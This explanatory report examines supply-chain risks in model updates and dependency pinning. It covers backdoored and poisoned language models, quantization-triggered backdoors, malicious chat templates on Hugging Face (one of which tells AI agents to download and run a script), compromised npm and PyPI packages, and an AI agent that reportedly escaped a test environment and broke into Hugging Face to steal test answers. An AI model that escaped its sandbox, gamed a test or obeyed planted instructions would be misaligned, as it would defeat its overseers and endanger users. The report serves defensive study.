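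The attack cut the largest model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a test made of real software faults, from 33.7% of tasks solved to 6.7%. A regular user would probably notice a coding assistant getting that much worse overnight. The two smaller models had solved none of the tasks before the attack, so their scores could not fall.

Such a loss is not inevitable. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to use tools in a simulated shop and included 200 poisoned examples, 5% of the total. A 7-billion-parameter model leaked customer data in 99.7% of triggered cases, yet completed about as many tasks as a model trained on clean data. Their backdoors also lasted longer than the basic ones of Zhan and colleagues. After further training on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in one setting and at 100% in another. The two groups used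 different tasks and planted their backdoors differently, so it is hard to predict how much of a given backdoor would survive further training.

An honest publisher could also release a backdoored model without knowing it, if an attacker had placed poisoned documents in the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish when triggered. A publisher who retrains on newly collected web text could pick up such documents between versions.

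### Compressed copies

Most people who run large models at home use compressed copies, because the originals do not fit in their computers' memory. This compression, known as quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, partly by rounding. If a format could store only multiples of 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 would become 0.3. Many different originals therefore compress to the same model, so an attacker can publish an original that behaves well but becomes harmful when somebody compresses it.

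Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (ICML 2025) that this works for the most widely used kind of GGUF compression. They trained a model to misbehave and estimated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. They then trained the bad behavior away while keeping every weight within its estimated range. The resulting model passed tests at full precision, but compression largely restored the bad behavior. Approximate estimates were enough, even though this kind of compression chooses its rounding steps for whole blocks of weights together.

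In the main test, the bad behavior was writing code with security holes. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote code free of detectable holes 71.5% of the time. The attacked version scored 100% at full precision, so a careful user might have preferred it. After compression to one of nine common formats, it scored between 11.3% and 44.4%. The same attacked model covered all nine formats, so the attacker did not need to guess which one people would use. General knowledge scores hardly changed except in the smallest formats, where compression does some damage even without an attack.

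The attack also made compressed models mention a brand name in up to 85.9% of answers and refuse up to 31.7% of harmless requests. At full precision, both rates were under 2%. The effect varied a good deal with the behavior and the format.

The person who compresses and uploads the model can be acting honestly. Model makers often release only the full-precision weights and leave compression to volunteers, so a harmful update can pass through a volunteer's account to people who never visit the original repository. Testing the original tells users little about the compressed file, so they have to test the file they will run. Egashira and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the weights before compression removed the effect in their code tests, but the right amount differed between models, and too much made the model worse.

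### Readable and unreadable changes

Most files in a repository are text, so a person can compare two versions and see exactly what changed. Attackers can make code hard to follow, but obscure code is itself suspicious in a file that should only describe a model. Weights can't be read this way, because a model with 8 billion parameters is a list of 8 billion numbers, and honest retraining can change nearly all of them.

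The way training works explains why the harmful part does not stand out. Each training example nudges many weights by a tiny amount, and the nudges add up. If *W* stands for all the weights, then roughly

*W*(new) − *W*(old) = changes from honest examples + changes from poisoned examples

A user who has both versions can calculate the left side exactly, but this gives only the sum of its two parts. Without the training data, there is no simple way to separate them. The publisher's own account doesn't help much either, because so many weight changes on Hugging Face are undocumented.

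But if the weight file's hash is the same, the update changed only files that a person can read. If an update is supposed to correct only the documentation, a new weight hash needs an explanation.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that makes some progress on the harder case. The method subtracts the old weights from the new and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions of change. It then monitors how closely the model's internal activity aligns with those directions as the model runs, and raises an alarm when the alignment leaves its usual range. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, it caught between 93% and 100% of triggered uses and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones.

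Boisvert and colleagues tried the same method on their own backdoored agents. It again caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks in one setting and all of them in the other, making it useless in practice. They attributed the false alarms to the data used to set the usual range, which did not resemble the agents' real work closely enough. A user who updates a model is better placed in one respect, because they may still have both the old weights and records of ordinary use. But this method detects a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, after the user has installed the update.

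## Recorded cases of releases that turned malicious

In the cases recorded so far, attackers have mostly changed things that a person could have read. The five cases below date from September 2025 to November 2026 and involve chat templates, program code and moved tags. None relied on altered weights. Only one took place on a model hub. The others took place on npm, PyPI and GitHub, and they apply to models to different degrees.

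### Mir2k, a model armed after release

The closest match to a malicious model update involves a new Hugging Face account called Mir2k. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account's owner created 14 repositories on 22 November 2026. Twelve were empty and were named after models people expected companies to release soon, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which are copies of known models altered to refuse fewer requests. The owner uploaded these as GGUF files on 22 and 24 November.

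Both files had a Windows program attached after the end of the weights. A GGUF file's header lists where each block of weights begins and ends, and software such as llama.cpp and LM Studio reads only those ranges, so the extra data did not affect how the models loaded or answered. The chat templates were clean at this stage.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the owner replaced the templates in both models on 26 November, and again about nine hours later. The new templates added a hidden instruction that made the model begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command line. If a user pasted in the command and ran it, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. The program could then copy saved browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Loading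 the model or chatting with it did not start the program.

Düzgün, who publishes under the name Malspark, found the two models on the day of the rewrite in a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, 226,310 of which held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, all still online on 27 November. Hugging Face had disabled them by the time Faisal's article appeared on 28 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, confirmed this through the hub's programming interface on 29 November. The harmful templates were therefore available for three days at most.

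The two Mir2k models had 1,488 and 458 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün's title refers to "2400+ Victims", but that figure is based on the 2,428 downloads of all five models, not on a count of people. Nobody knows how many computers the program infected, and many people who downloaded a model may never have run the command.

These counts are also running totals, so they don't show how many downloads followed the rewrite. Faisal reports that the total for all five models had risen to 2,807 by 28 November, which suggests that at least 379 downloads came after the templates changed. Some of those were probably by researchers and curious readers, since Düzgün had published the findings by then.

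Few existing users are likely to have received the new template, because they would have had to download a file of several gigabytes again. The rewrite would mainly have affected people who first downloaded the models on or after 26 November, and they would have been just as exposed if the template had been harmful from the start.

The earlier versions were benign only in the sense that they behaved like ordinary models. Someone who kept a file from before 26 November would never have seen the PowerShell command, but the file already contained malware, although nothing yet started it. An inspector could have caught the files on the first day by comparing their actual length with the length that the header implies. If a publisher's early versions are clean, inspecting them will reveal no such sign. Mir2k is good evidence that an attacker on a model hub has used an update to activate malware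 in a model, but it provides little evidence about attackers who start by publishing clean versions.

Düzgün describes the method as planting the program first and arming it later, and found no earlier public report of an attack that combined the two steps in this way. The delay may have a simpler explanation, because the attacker seems to have still been testing. The first PowerShell command worked only if the model was in one particular folder, and its replacement nine hours later searched the user's whole profile.

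The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November. These seem to have been harmful from the start. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted an instruction to download and run a script. The instruction was aimed at AI agents with permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown. Hugging Face had removed the model, but a copy was still in Ollama's library on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen confirmed from its hash that it was the same file.

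### postmark-mcp, a tool for AI assistants

An MCP server is a program that gives an AI assistant a tool, such as access to a calendar or a database, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let an assistant send email through Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, the security company that raised the alarm, the publisher had taken Postmark's code from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name.

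Fifteen versions of the npm package postmark-mcp worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every email to an address at the publisher's domain. Recipients cannot see blind copies, and the AI assistant using the package received the same confirmation as before. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reports no other notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, the last release.

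Accounts of the case differ on how long the publisher behaved well. Koi writes of a tool that can be "completely legitimate for months" and then turn, but this is a general warning with no dates. Snyk's timeline is much better evidence, and it dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in the public malware database OSV, confirms 1.0.16 as the first harmful version but does not date the releases. The clean period was therefore most likely two days or less.

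The fifteen good versions were weak evidence that the package was safe, because a publisher can release that many in an afternoon. Two days is very little time for a publisher to earn a reputation, so much of the trust probably came from Postmark's name and a developer profile that looked genuine. Users could have judged the package better by its age than by its number of releases.

Koi put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week. It assumed that a fifth of these were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess. The real figures may well be lower, because automated mirrors and security scanners also download new npm releases, and this package had many releases in a few days.

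The harmful code was available for eight to ten days. Koi asked the publisher for an explanation but got none. The publisher then deleted the package, but copies already installed kept forwarding email until someone removed them.

One added line could make custom code in a model repository malicious in much the same way. The attack would be harder to spot in an MCP server, though, because these servers normally send data to outside services. A text model's loading code has less reason to contact an unfamiliar server, so a reviewer or a firewall is more likely to notice if it does.

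### axios, a stolen account with a vast audience

Axios is a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it through the npm account of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. The attacker had got into the account by deceiving Saayman, who later wrote a detailed postmortem. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, mentions impersonation and a fake workspace on the messaging service Slack. Saayman names the North Korean group UNC1069 in his postmortem, according to Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat*.

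The attacker had prepared the ground. Endor Labs (2026) gives the following times, all in UTC:

- At 05:57 on 30 March a package called plain-crypto-js, version 4.2.0, appeared on npm.
- At 23:59 that day came version 4.2.1 of the same package.
- At 00:21 on 31 March the attacker published axios 1.14.1, for users of the current series.
- At 01:00 came axios 0.30.4, for people who had stayed on the older series.

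The malicious axios versions listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency, a package that npm installs along with the one the user asked for. Axios did not need this package, which was there to install a program that gave the attacker remote control of Windows, macOS and Linux machines. Version 1.14.1 was available for about three and a half hours and version 0.30.4 for just under three before npm removed them.

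SafeDep's *axios Compromised* (2026) points out that axios 1.14.0 came from the project's automated release system, but someone published the malicious 1.14.1 by hand. The project's GitHub repository also had no tag for 1.14.1. Anyone who checked for these differences could have seen that something was wrong, but hardly anyone checks before installing.

Estimates of axios's weekly downloads range from over 100 million (Trend Micro, 2026) to over 300 million (Techzine). At those rates, there would be between 2 and 6 million downloads across all versions in an ordinary three and a half hours. Only some of those would have been the malicious versions, since many projects use a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. According to SANS (2026), a security training organisation, projects were safe if their lockfile named a clean version or if they stopped packages from running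 scripts during installation.

Someone who stole a model publisher's account could reach fewer machines than someone who stole an npm publisher's account, because an npm package can run a script as soon as it is installed and most models cannot. But the attack would be easier in one respect, because a single upload to the model's main branch would be enough, whereas the axios attacker had to publish twice to reach both release series.

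### Trivy and LiteLLM, one theft that led to another

Trivy is a free program that searches software for known security holes. Many projects run it automatically on GitHub each time they change their code, and the file that sets up these runs usually refers to Trivy by a version tag. In March 2026 attackers with stolen access moved existing version tags to malicious code. A project that had used one of those tags for months ran the malicious code at its next check, even though its setup file had not changed. A setup file that named the full commit hash would have kept fetching the old code.

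Of the software cases, the method used in the Trivy attack applies most directly to model hubs, since publishers can move tags on Hugging Face too. No recorded attack on a model has yet used a moved tag.

On 23 March a participant on the same security mailing list wrote that the attack was still going on and seemed to be growing. The next day Coopersmith (2026) reported in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* that the attackers had apparently used Trivy to break into other packages.

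One of these was LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use language models from many companies through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained malicious code and were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI then quarantined them, which stops further downloads. The LiteLLM team believes the attackers got in through Trivy, which the project used for security checks in its automated release process. A tool that runs in that process may be able to read the passwords and tokens used to publish new versions.

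People who used LiteLLM's official Docker container image were unaffected because the team builds it from a list of exact versions, which did not include the malicious ones. LiteLLM (2026) reported after a public meeting that the team had also checked the last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and that an outside company, Veria Labs, had reviewed the result. A similar review of Mir2k's early files would have found the hidden program.

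Datadog (2026) compared the methods of these two large campaigns, which took place in the same month, and judged with reasonable confidence that the axios attack was unrelated to the campaign against Trivy and LiteLLM. Trivy and LiteLLM should probably count as one event, so the five cases amount to four independent attacks.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | Route to control | Clean period | Live time | Downloads | Who was safe |
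|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | The publisher's own account | Two to four days, with the malware already in the files | Three days at most after the rewrite | 1,946 by 27 November, before and after the rewrite | Anyone who did not run the PowerShell command, including all who kept an earlier file |
| postmark-mcp | The publisher's own account, under another company's name | Two days or less | Eight to ten days | About 1,500 a week | Users who stayed on 1.0.15 or earlier |
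| axios | A maintainer's stolen account | Years of honest releases | About 3.5 hours and just under 3 hours | 100 to 300 million a week, all versions | Projects with a clean version in their lockfile, or with install scripts blocked |
| Trivy | Stolen access, used to move existing tags | Years of honest releases | Attack still under way on 23 March | – | Projects that named a full commit hash |
| LiteLLM | Stolen access, probably through Trivy | Years of honest releases | About 40 minutes | – | Users of the official Docker image, and anyone fixed to an earlier version |

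The projects that had long clean periods were all honest ones that lost control of their releases. The two publishers who were themselves the attackers behaved well for a few days, and both used well-known names that belonged to others, one Postmark's and the other that of the Qwen family of models. There is no recorded case of an attacker on a model hub spending months earning trust.

The live times are short enough to make a waiting period look attractive, but they come from a handful of attacks that somebody noticed.

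### Attacks that nobody has noticed

The record includes only attacks that someone has discovered, so it overrepresents those that are easy to notice. Suppose that 100 malicious updates began on the same day a year ago. Defenders found 50 of them within a day, and each of the other 50 had a 1% chance of discovery per month. The record would now include all of the first 50 and about 6 of the others. A reader would conclude that about nine out of ten malicious updates are found within a day, when the true share is half and about 44 are still online. These numbers are invented, but other numbers would bias the record in the same direction.

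The Mir2k attack was bound to make somebody suspicious, because the model opened every answer with a PowerShell command, whatever the question. Antivirus programs still did not flag the files. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face, according to its documentation, scans only files under 2 GB for viruses, and most models the size of this one exceed that limit.

Several discoveries of malicious code on Hugging Face depended on the attackers' mistakes. Antipov reports that Pluto Security found the first wave of the cryptocurrency mining campaign because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. The hub's automated scanners had missed it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harmful part was ordinary Python code. The program in the fake Llama model of November 2026 ran on the attacker's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the attacker's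 passwords. According to ThreatRoundup, the hub gave no warning about the same attacker's next model.

Düzgün's scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, but this result cannot be used to estimate how common malicious models are, because the scan searched only for harmful chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. It would have missed a harmful Python file like the one in the mining campaign, or a backdoor in the weights. The scan also recorded the state of the hub on a single day. Had it run on 25 November, it would have found nothing harmful in Mir2k's templates and would have detected the account only through the extra data at the end of its files. It would have missed an attacker who had not yet added anything malicious.

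Even after a malicious release is discovered, the number of victims can be hard to establish. The axios malware deleted itself after running and left a harmless-looking copy of its package behind. United Nations University (2026) warned that inspecting the installed files would show nothing wrong, and advised anyone who had installed axios while the malicious release was available to assume their machine was compromised. Registry records show to the minute how long such a release was available, but the number of infected machines may never be known.

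In a famous case from ordinary software, an attacker put a backdoor into the compression library xz in 2024, after making useful contributions to it for more than two years. An engineer found the backdoor while investigating why logins on a test machine took half a second longer than usual. The attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the backdoor had been slightly faster.

A backdoor in a model's weights would be even harder to discover by accident. All five attacks above ran or tried to run a program, and programs leave traces such as unfamiliar processes and connections to strange servers. Altered weights leave no such traces. If a coding model began to suggest insecure code on one narrow topic after an update, most users would assume the model had made an ordinary mistake, and few would think to compare it with the previous version.

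## Why fixed versions protect users, and when they do not

A program that loads a model by its full commit hash gets the same files every time, whatever the publisher uploads later. According to reddotrocket's *Silent Injection*, this prevents an attacker from silently substituting other files. That is true of the files under the hash, but the user's safety depends on four conditions:

1. The reference depends only on the content of the files, so nobody can put other files under it.
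2. The reference covers everything that runs when the model loads and answers.
3. The version was clean when the user chose it.
4. No part of the system looks up the model's name again later.

If all four hold, a malicious update cannot reach the user before the user's next update. Suppose a user tests a set of files *F* and records its hash, H(*F*). Months later, a new machine requests that hash and receives files *G*, with H(*G*) = H(*F*). If the hash function is sound, it is practically impossible to construct different files with the same hash, so *G* and *F* are the same files. If they include everything that runs and were clean when tested, they are still clean. This does not depend on the publisher's honesty after the test, so the user is equally protected whether the publisher turns malicious or a thief steals the account.

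In practice, each of the four conditions can fail.

### References that a publisher can move

A tag such as v1.0.0 does not guarantee a fixed version, because its publisher can move it, as the attackers in the Trivy case did. Under rule *B615* of the code checker Bandit, a load call with `revision="v1.0.0"` is as unsafe as one with `revision="main"` or no revision, and the remedy is a commit hash. A team can run such a check over all its code in minutes. Saraf and Balassiano advise searching widely, because they found model names in default arguments, example notebooks and documentation as well as in ordinary load calls.

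Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* tells users to give the full commit hash, not just its first seven characters. The guide also shows that a revision can be a pull request, such as `refs/pr/3`. A pull request's files come from whoever proposed them, even though they appear under the publisher's name, and its commits have hashes too. A hash therefore determines which files a user gets, but it doesn't prove that the publisher approved them. Anyone who copies a hash from a tutorial or forum post should check that it appears in the history of the main branch.

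Git's 40-character hashes also have a theoretical weakness, though moved tags are a far more practical worry. The hashes come from SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. One person has to prepare both files in advance, so the method doesn't help a thief who takes over an account later. A publisher could in principle use it to prepare harmless and harmful versions of a code file with the same hash. Current versions of Git check for signs of known collision methods, and the weights are also protected by SHA-256, for which nobody has found a collision.

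### Hosted snapshots

With a hosted service, a dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` is only the company's promise to leave that version unchanged. None of the recorded malicious updates involved breaking such a promise, and a company that sells models has strong commercial reasons to keep it, but customers can check only indirectly whether it does.

One way to look for changes in a hosted model is to send it the same test questions every week and compare the answers. If a change affects a fraction *f* of all questions, then *n* randomly chosen questions will include at least one affected question with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 500 questions, a customer would have a 99% chance of including an affected question if the change affects one answer in a hundred, but only a 0.05% chance if it affects one in a million. The test would therefore almost certainly miss a backdoor with a rare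 trigger. Hosted models can also answer the same question differently from one day to the next, which makes small changes harder to recognise.

The company also decides when to retire a snapshot. Its customers then have to move to another version, whether or not they have finished testing it.

Cloud catalogues can give a similar false impression of a fixed version. The takeovers Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated on Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry worked because both platforms fetched some catalogue entries from Hugging Face by name. Google's verification mark applied to the name, not to a particular set of files.

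### Files from outside the pinned repository

A commit hash covers only one repository, but running a model often requires files from several places. Even when all the files are in one repository, a typical Transformers program loads the model in one line and the tokenizer in the next, and each line has its own `revision` argument. If only the first line specifies a hash, the second fetches the newest tokenizer files from main, usually including the chat template. An attacker could then change the template even though the user believes the model is pinned.

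Programs that serve models to many users have similar settings. vLLM's *Engine Arguments*, from an older release, lists separate options for the model's revision and the tokenizer's, each of which uses the default version if left unset. Red Hat's documentation for its AI Inference Server, which is based on vLLM, adds an option for the revision of the model's code. Some releases may apply the model's revision to the other parts automatically, but setting every revision explicitly has no drawback.

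| Part | What the user has to fix |
|---|---|
| Weights and configuration | The revision in the call that loads the model |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The revision in the call that loads the tokenizer |
| Custom code in another repository | The separate code revision |
| Base model used by an adapter | The revision in the call that loads the base model |
| Files that custom code downloads | The references inside that code |
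| Python packages | The exact version of every package, including indirect ones |

An adapter is a small file of weight changes that a program applies to a larger base model. Its configuration normally names the base model, often without specifying a commit. A user who pins the adapter may therefore still get a changed version of the base model, which supplies nearly all the weights. A fully fine-tuned model is safer in this respect because it contains its own copy of the weights, so later changes to the original don't affect it.

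Pinned custom code can also load another model by name, and that model can still change.

According to GitLab's advisory database, a fault in the Transformers library allowed a specially written model configuration to make the library download Python code from an attacker's repository and run it, even if the user had not consented by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. The code ran with all the user's permissions. Pinning such a model would have kept its configuration the same, but the attacker could still have changed the code it pointed to at any time. Version 5.3.0 fixed the fault.

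A team can test whether it has pinned everything by copying the files to its own disk, emptying the cache and loading the model with the network blocked. If some reference still leads to the hub, the load should fail. Saraf and Balassiano recommend keeping a local copy for sensitive systems, after scanning and checking the model.

### Versions that were harmful from the start

Pinning does not protect users if the version they pin is malicious. Anyone who had pinned the first upload of the Mir2k models would have kept a file that already contained malware. The same would be true of a backdoor in the weights, which users would be even less likely to notice.

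Developers use models that scanners have flagged. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in a public security database. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project, with over 21,000 mentions across more than 5,000 repositories. They also looked for recurring patterns in the Python code around these names. None of the patterns included a step to verify a model's origin or make it safe before loading it.

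One of the flagged models, a small text classifier called lxyuan/distilbert-student, had about 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. Five of those repositories shipped container images with the model inside. A container image is one of the strictest kinds of fixed version because it holds the files themselves and doesn't need to look up the model by name, but it also preserves any problems they already had.

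A flag in this database is weak evidence of an attack, because the database flags both deliberate malware and files that a scanner merely considers dangerous. It lists the classifier because opening the model's Pickle file can run code. The figures from Nguyen and colleagues therefore don't measure how many projects have pinned a malicious model, but they show that a model's presence in many projects, or in a production image, is poor evidence that anyone checked it.

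### When a name changes hands

Pinning a model to a commit hash works well against someone who registers a deleted account's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports that researchers advise pinning a revision to ensure users get only the trusted version, even if the name has a new owner.

Suppose a program asks for the old name and the old commit hash. A machine with the files in its cache never contacts the new owner's repository. On a machine with an empty cache, the load fails if the new repository lacks that commit. If the new owner has uploaded a copy of the old history that includes the commit, the program gets the original files.

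The danger comes from how people react to the error. A developer rushing to fix a broken program may delete the revision from the call. The model loads again, but the program now runs the stranger's newest version. A missing commit is a reason to check who owns the repository before changing anything.

Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the security company Sonatype, similarly says in Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* that "names aren't provenance", meaning that a name alone does not prove where a model came from. He recommends checking fixed identifiers whenever a team builds its software. He adds that some package registries put a placeholder on deleted names so that nobody else can take them.

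### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

An attacker inside the hub is a harder problem for users of fixed versions, because the hub delivers the files. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's detailed account. OpenAI had been testing how well the agent could exploit software faults, and the agent escaped from the test environment, apparently to steal the solutions to the test from Hugging Face. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions between 9 and 13 July.

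The agent got in through the service that processes uploaded datasets. From there, it collected passwords and keys and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The available evidence indicates that the agent did not alter any model files. On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) repeated the company's statement about the models. The longer account added that the agent had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and that the attack had affected no other customer-facing models or packages.

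noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agent gained permission to change the source code of the company's own software and opened a pull request. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, and the published packages matched their expected digests. All of this comes from Hugging Face, and noze noted that no independent investigator had yet confirmed it. The conclusion that the models are unchanged is still probably correct, because the agent seems to have been looking for test answers and had little reason to alter them, and the company had some of the agent's own logs to work from.

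If an attacker had replaced model files inside the hub, users with a pinned version already on disk would have been safe, since their programs would not have downloaded it again. New machines would have been less safe, because when a client requests a file under a commit hash, the hub supplies both the file and the hash of that file. An attacker with enough control could have supplied a harmful file along with a hash that matched it, and nobody would have checked that the delivered files produced the pinned commit hash.

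Users can do this check themselves by recording the SHA-256 hash of every file when they first test a model, keeping the list outside the hub and comparing it with the hashes of later downloads. They can also copy the whole repository with Git, which recomputes the hashes of the files it receives. The weights are downloaded separately, and their hashes have to match those in the pointer files. Neither method would help if the attacker had changed Transformers itself, because the altered library would run alongside a genuine model.

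### The moment of update

When a user moves the pin to a new commit, the old hash gives no information about the new files. The user has to judge the new version as if it were a first download, except that they can compare it with the old one. Pinning lets the user choose when to update, but this helps only if they use the time before updating, for example to read the changes or wait for other people to find faults.

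A user who pins a bad version can be worse off than one who follows main. Suppose an attacker uploads a malicious version on Monday and the publisher restores the clean files on Thursday. Programs that follow main get the clean files the next time they load the model. A team that updated on Tuesday and pinned the new hash keeps the malicious version. On Hugging Face, the publisher may well repair the model by adding a new commit. The bad commit then stays in the history, so the team's new machines can keep downloading it without an error. npm and PyPI normally remove the malicious release, so new installations at least fail.

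Suppose a malicious version stays on main for three days and nobody warns the users. A program that reloads main every day will run it for about three days. A team that updates every 90 days without checking anything has a 3 in 90 chance of picking up the malicious version, but will then run it for 90 days, so its average exposure is also three days.

Whether pinning helps the team depends on the type of harm. If the update steals passwords as soon as it loads, the pinned team is thirty times less likely to suffer the theft. If the update makes a medical assistant give slightly worse advice, the harm grows with every day of use, and pinning leaves the average harm unchanged. A warning would shorten the pinned team's exposure if the team keeps a list of the commits it uses and can look up the bad one.

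### The cost of missed fixes

Users who pin a version also miss later fixes. For software that loads models, these are often security fixes. The Transformers library, for example, had at least two security flaws in 2026 that could have remained in a pinned installation.

Updates can introduce security holes as well as close them. Version 5.3.0 of the Transformers library fixed the fault that let a model configuration run outside code. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes another fault, in versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1. The library could download a model's Python files and write them to disk before checking whether the user had allowed custom code. A team that moved to 5.3.0 to fix the first fault and then stopped updating would still have the second. That fault arrived with 4.49.0, so someone on an older release would not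 have it.

Old faults in the library are less dangerous if the model is also pinned. An attacker needs a specially written configuration to exploit the fault in the GitLab entry, and a clean model that never changes doesn't contain one. The team is at risk again when it loads a new model or moves its existing one to a new commit. Anyone who can send text to the model may be able to exploit other faults, and pinning the model doesn't protect against those. Teams therefore have reason to update the loading software more often than the model.

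### A simulation of pinning on npm

The best measurements of the benefits and drawbacks of pinning come from ordinary software. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) examines npm, where a program's developers choose its direct dependencies. Those packages have their own dependencies, which become the program's indirect dependencies, and the packages' developers decide which versions of these to accept. The GitHub projects studied had a median of 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies, excluding those needed only for development.

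The researchers took random samples of 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 active GitHub repositories that used npm. They made two copies of each project. One kept the developers' version rules, which often accept a range such as "2.1.0 or any later 2.x". The other fixed every direct dependency at the lowest version in its range. They used an npm feature to install both copies as if it were September 2022, and again at four later dates up to September 2023. The simulated year included no manual updates, so the results describe people who fix their versions and then leave them unchanged.

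| Average per project | Original rules | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies that accept new versions automatically | 432.35 | 427.83 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with known security holes | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in more than one version | 22.38 | 23.51 |

Pinning reduced the number of places where a malicious update could enter automatically by only about 1%. It also left projects with 27% more dependencies with known security holes and 47% more outdated direct dependencies. Regular updates would have reduced both problems but required more work.

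The averages hide a difference between small and large projects. He and colleagues fitted a statistical model that compared each project with its own pinned version. If *n* is the number of packages in the project's dependency graph and *f* is the number of dependencies that accept new versions automatically, pinning changes ln(*f* + 1) by about

−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*)

For a project with 10 packages, this means pinning creates about 28% fewer openings for a malicious update. With 100 packages, it creates about 12% fewer. The researchers calculate that the reduction reaches zero at 498 packages (the rounded coefficients above give about 480). With 2,000 packages, pinning creates about 12% more openings. About 26% of the GitHub repositories had at least 498 packages.

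Pinning can increase exposure because of how npm handles version conflicts. Suppose a program uses a charting package, and both depend on the same date library. If both accept any 2.x version, npm can install one shared copy. If the program pins version 2.1.0 but the charting package needs at least 2.3.0, npm installs both versions. Each may bring in further packages, many of which accept new versions automatically.

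The study's finding concerns only direct dependencies, though its title is broader. He and colleagues recommend that developers of finished programs use a lockfile, which also fixes the versions of indirect dependencies. Lockfiles protected many projects from the malicious axios releases, and 44.21% of GitHub repositories in the sample had one. But when a developer publishes a package for others to build on, npm ignores that package's lockfile and chooses the indirect versions afresh for each user's installation.

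The number of openings is also only a rough measure of risk, because it counts every dependency equally, while an attacker may prefer a popular package or one with a single overworked maintainer.

### Coordinated pinning

He and colleagues also asked whether a few important packages could protect everyone else. They used a map of npm with about 1.57 million packages and 7.87 million dependencies, and supposed an attacker took over one of the 1,000 packages with the widest reach. With no defence, the attack would affect 1.93% of all npm downloads on average.

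They then supposed that the maintainers of up to 100 selected packages would pin their dependencies and review every update. The best choices were popular packages that lay on many of the paths connecting other packages. Pinning direct dependencies in 20 of these packages reduced the average reach of an attack by 12.21%, and doing so in 100 reduced it by 30.09%.

If those maintainers could also fix the versions of indirect dependencies for their users, the reductions would be 51.34% with 20 packages and 75.81% with 100. In the 100-package case, an attack would reach about 0.47% of downloads instead of 1.93%. npm would have to change to allow this, because it doesn't pass lockfiles on to other projects.

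These figures are optimistic because the simulation assumes that the chosen maintainers review updates immediately and recognise every malicious one. Real reviewers would miss some and take days over others, so the gains would be smaller. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the exact percentages because the simulation applies the same assumptions to both.

### From packages to models

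The finding that pinning can backfire almost certainly does not apply to model files. A program that runs a model usually refers to one to five repositories, and the user can often pin all of them. Hugging Face's client doesn't choose among version ranges or install extra copies to settle conflicts. Pinning one model therefore cannot add new, unpinned models to the program, and there is no equivalent of the threshold of 498.

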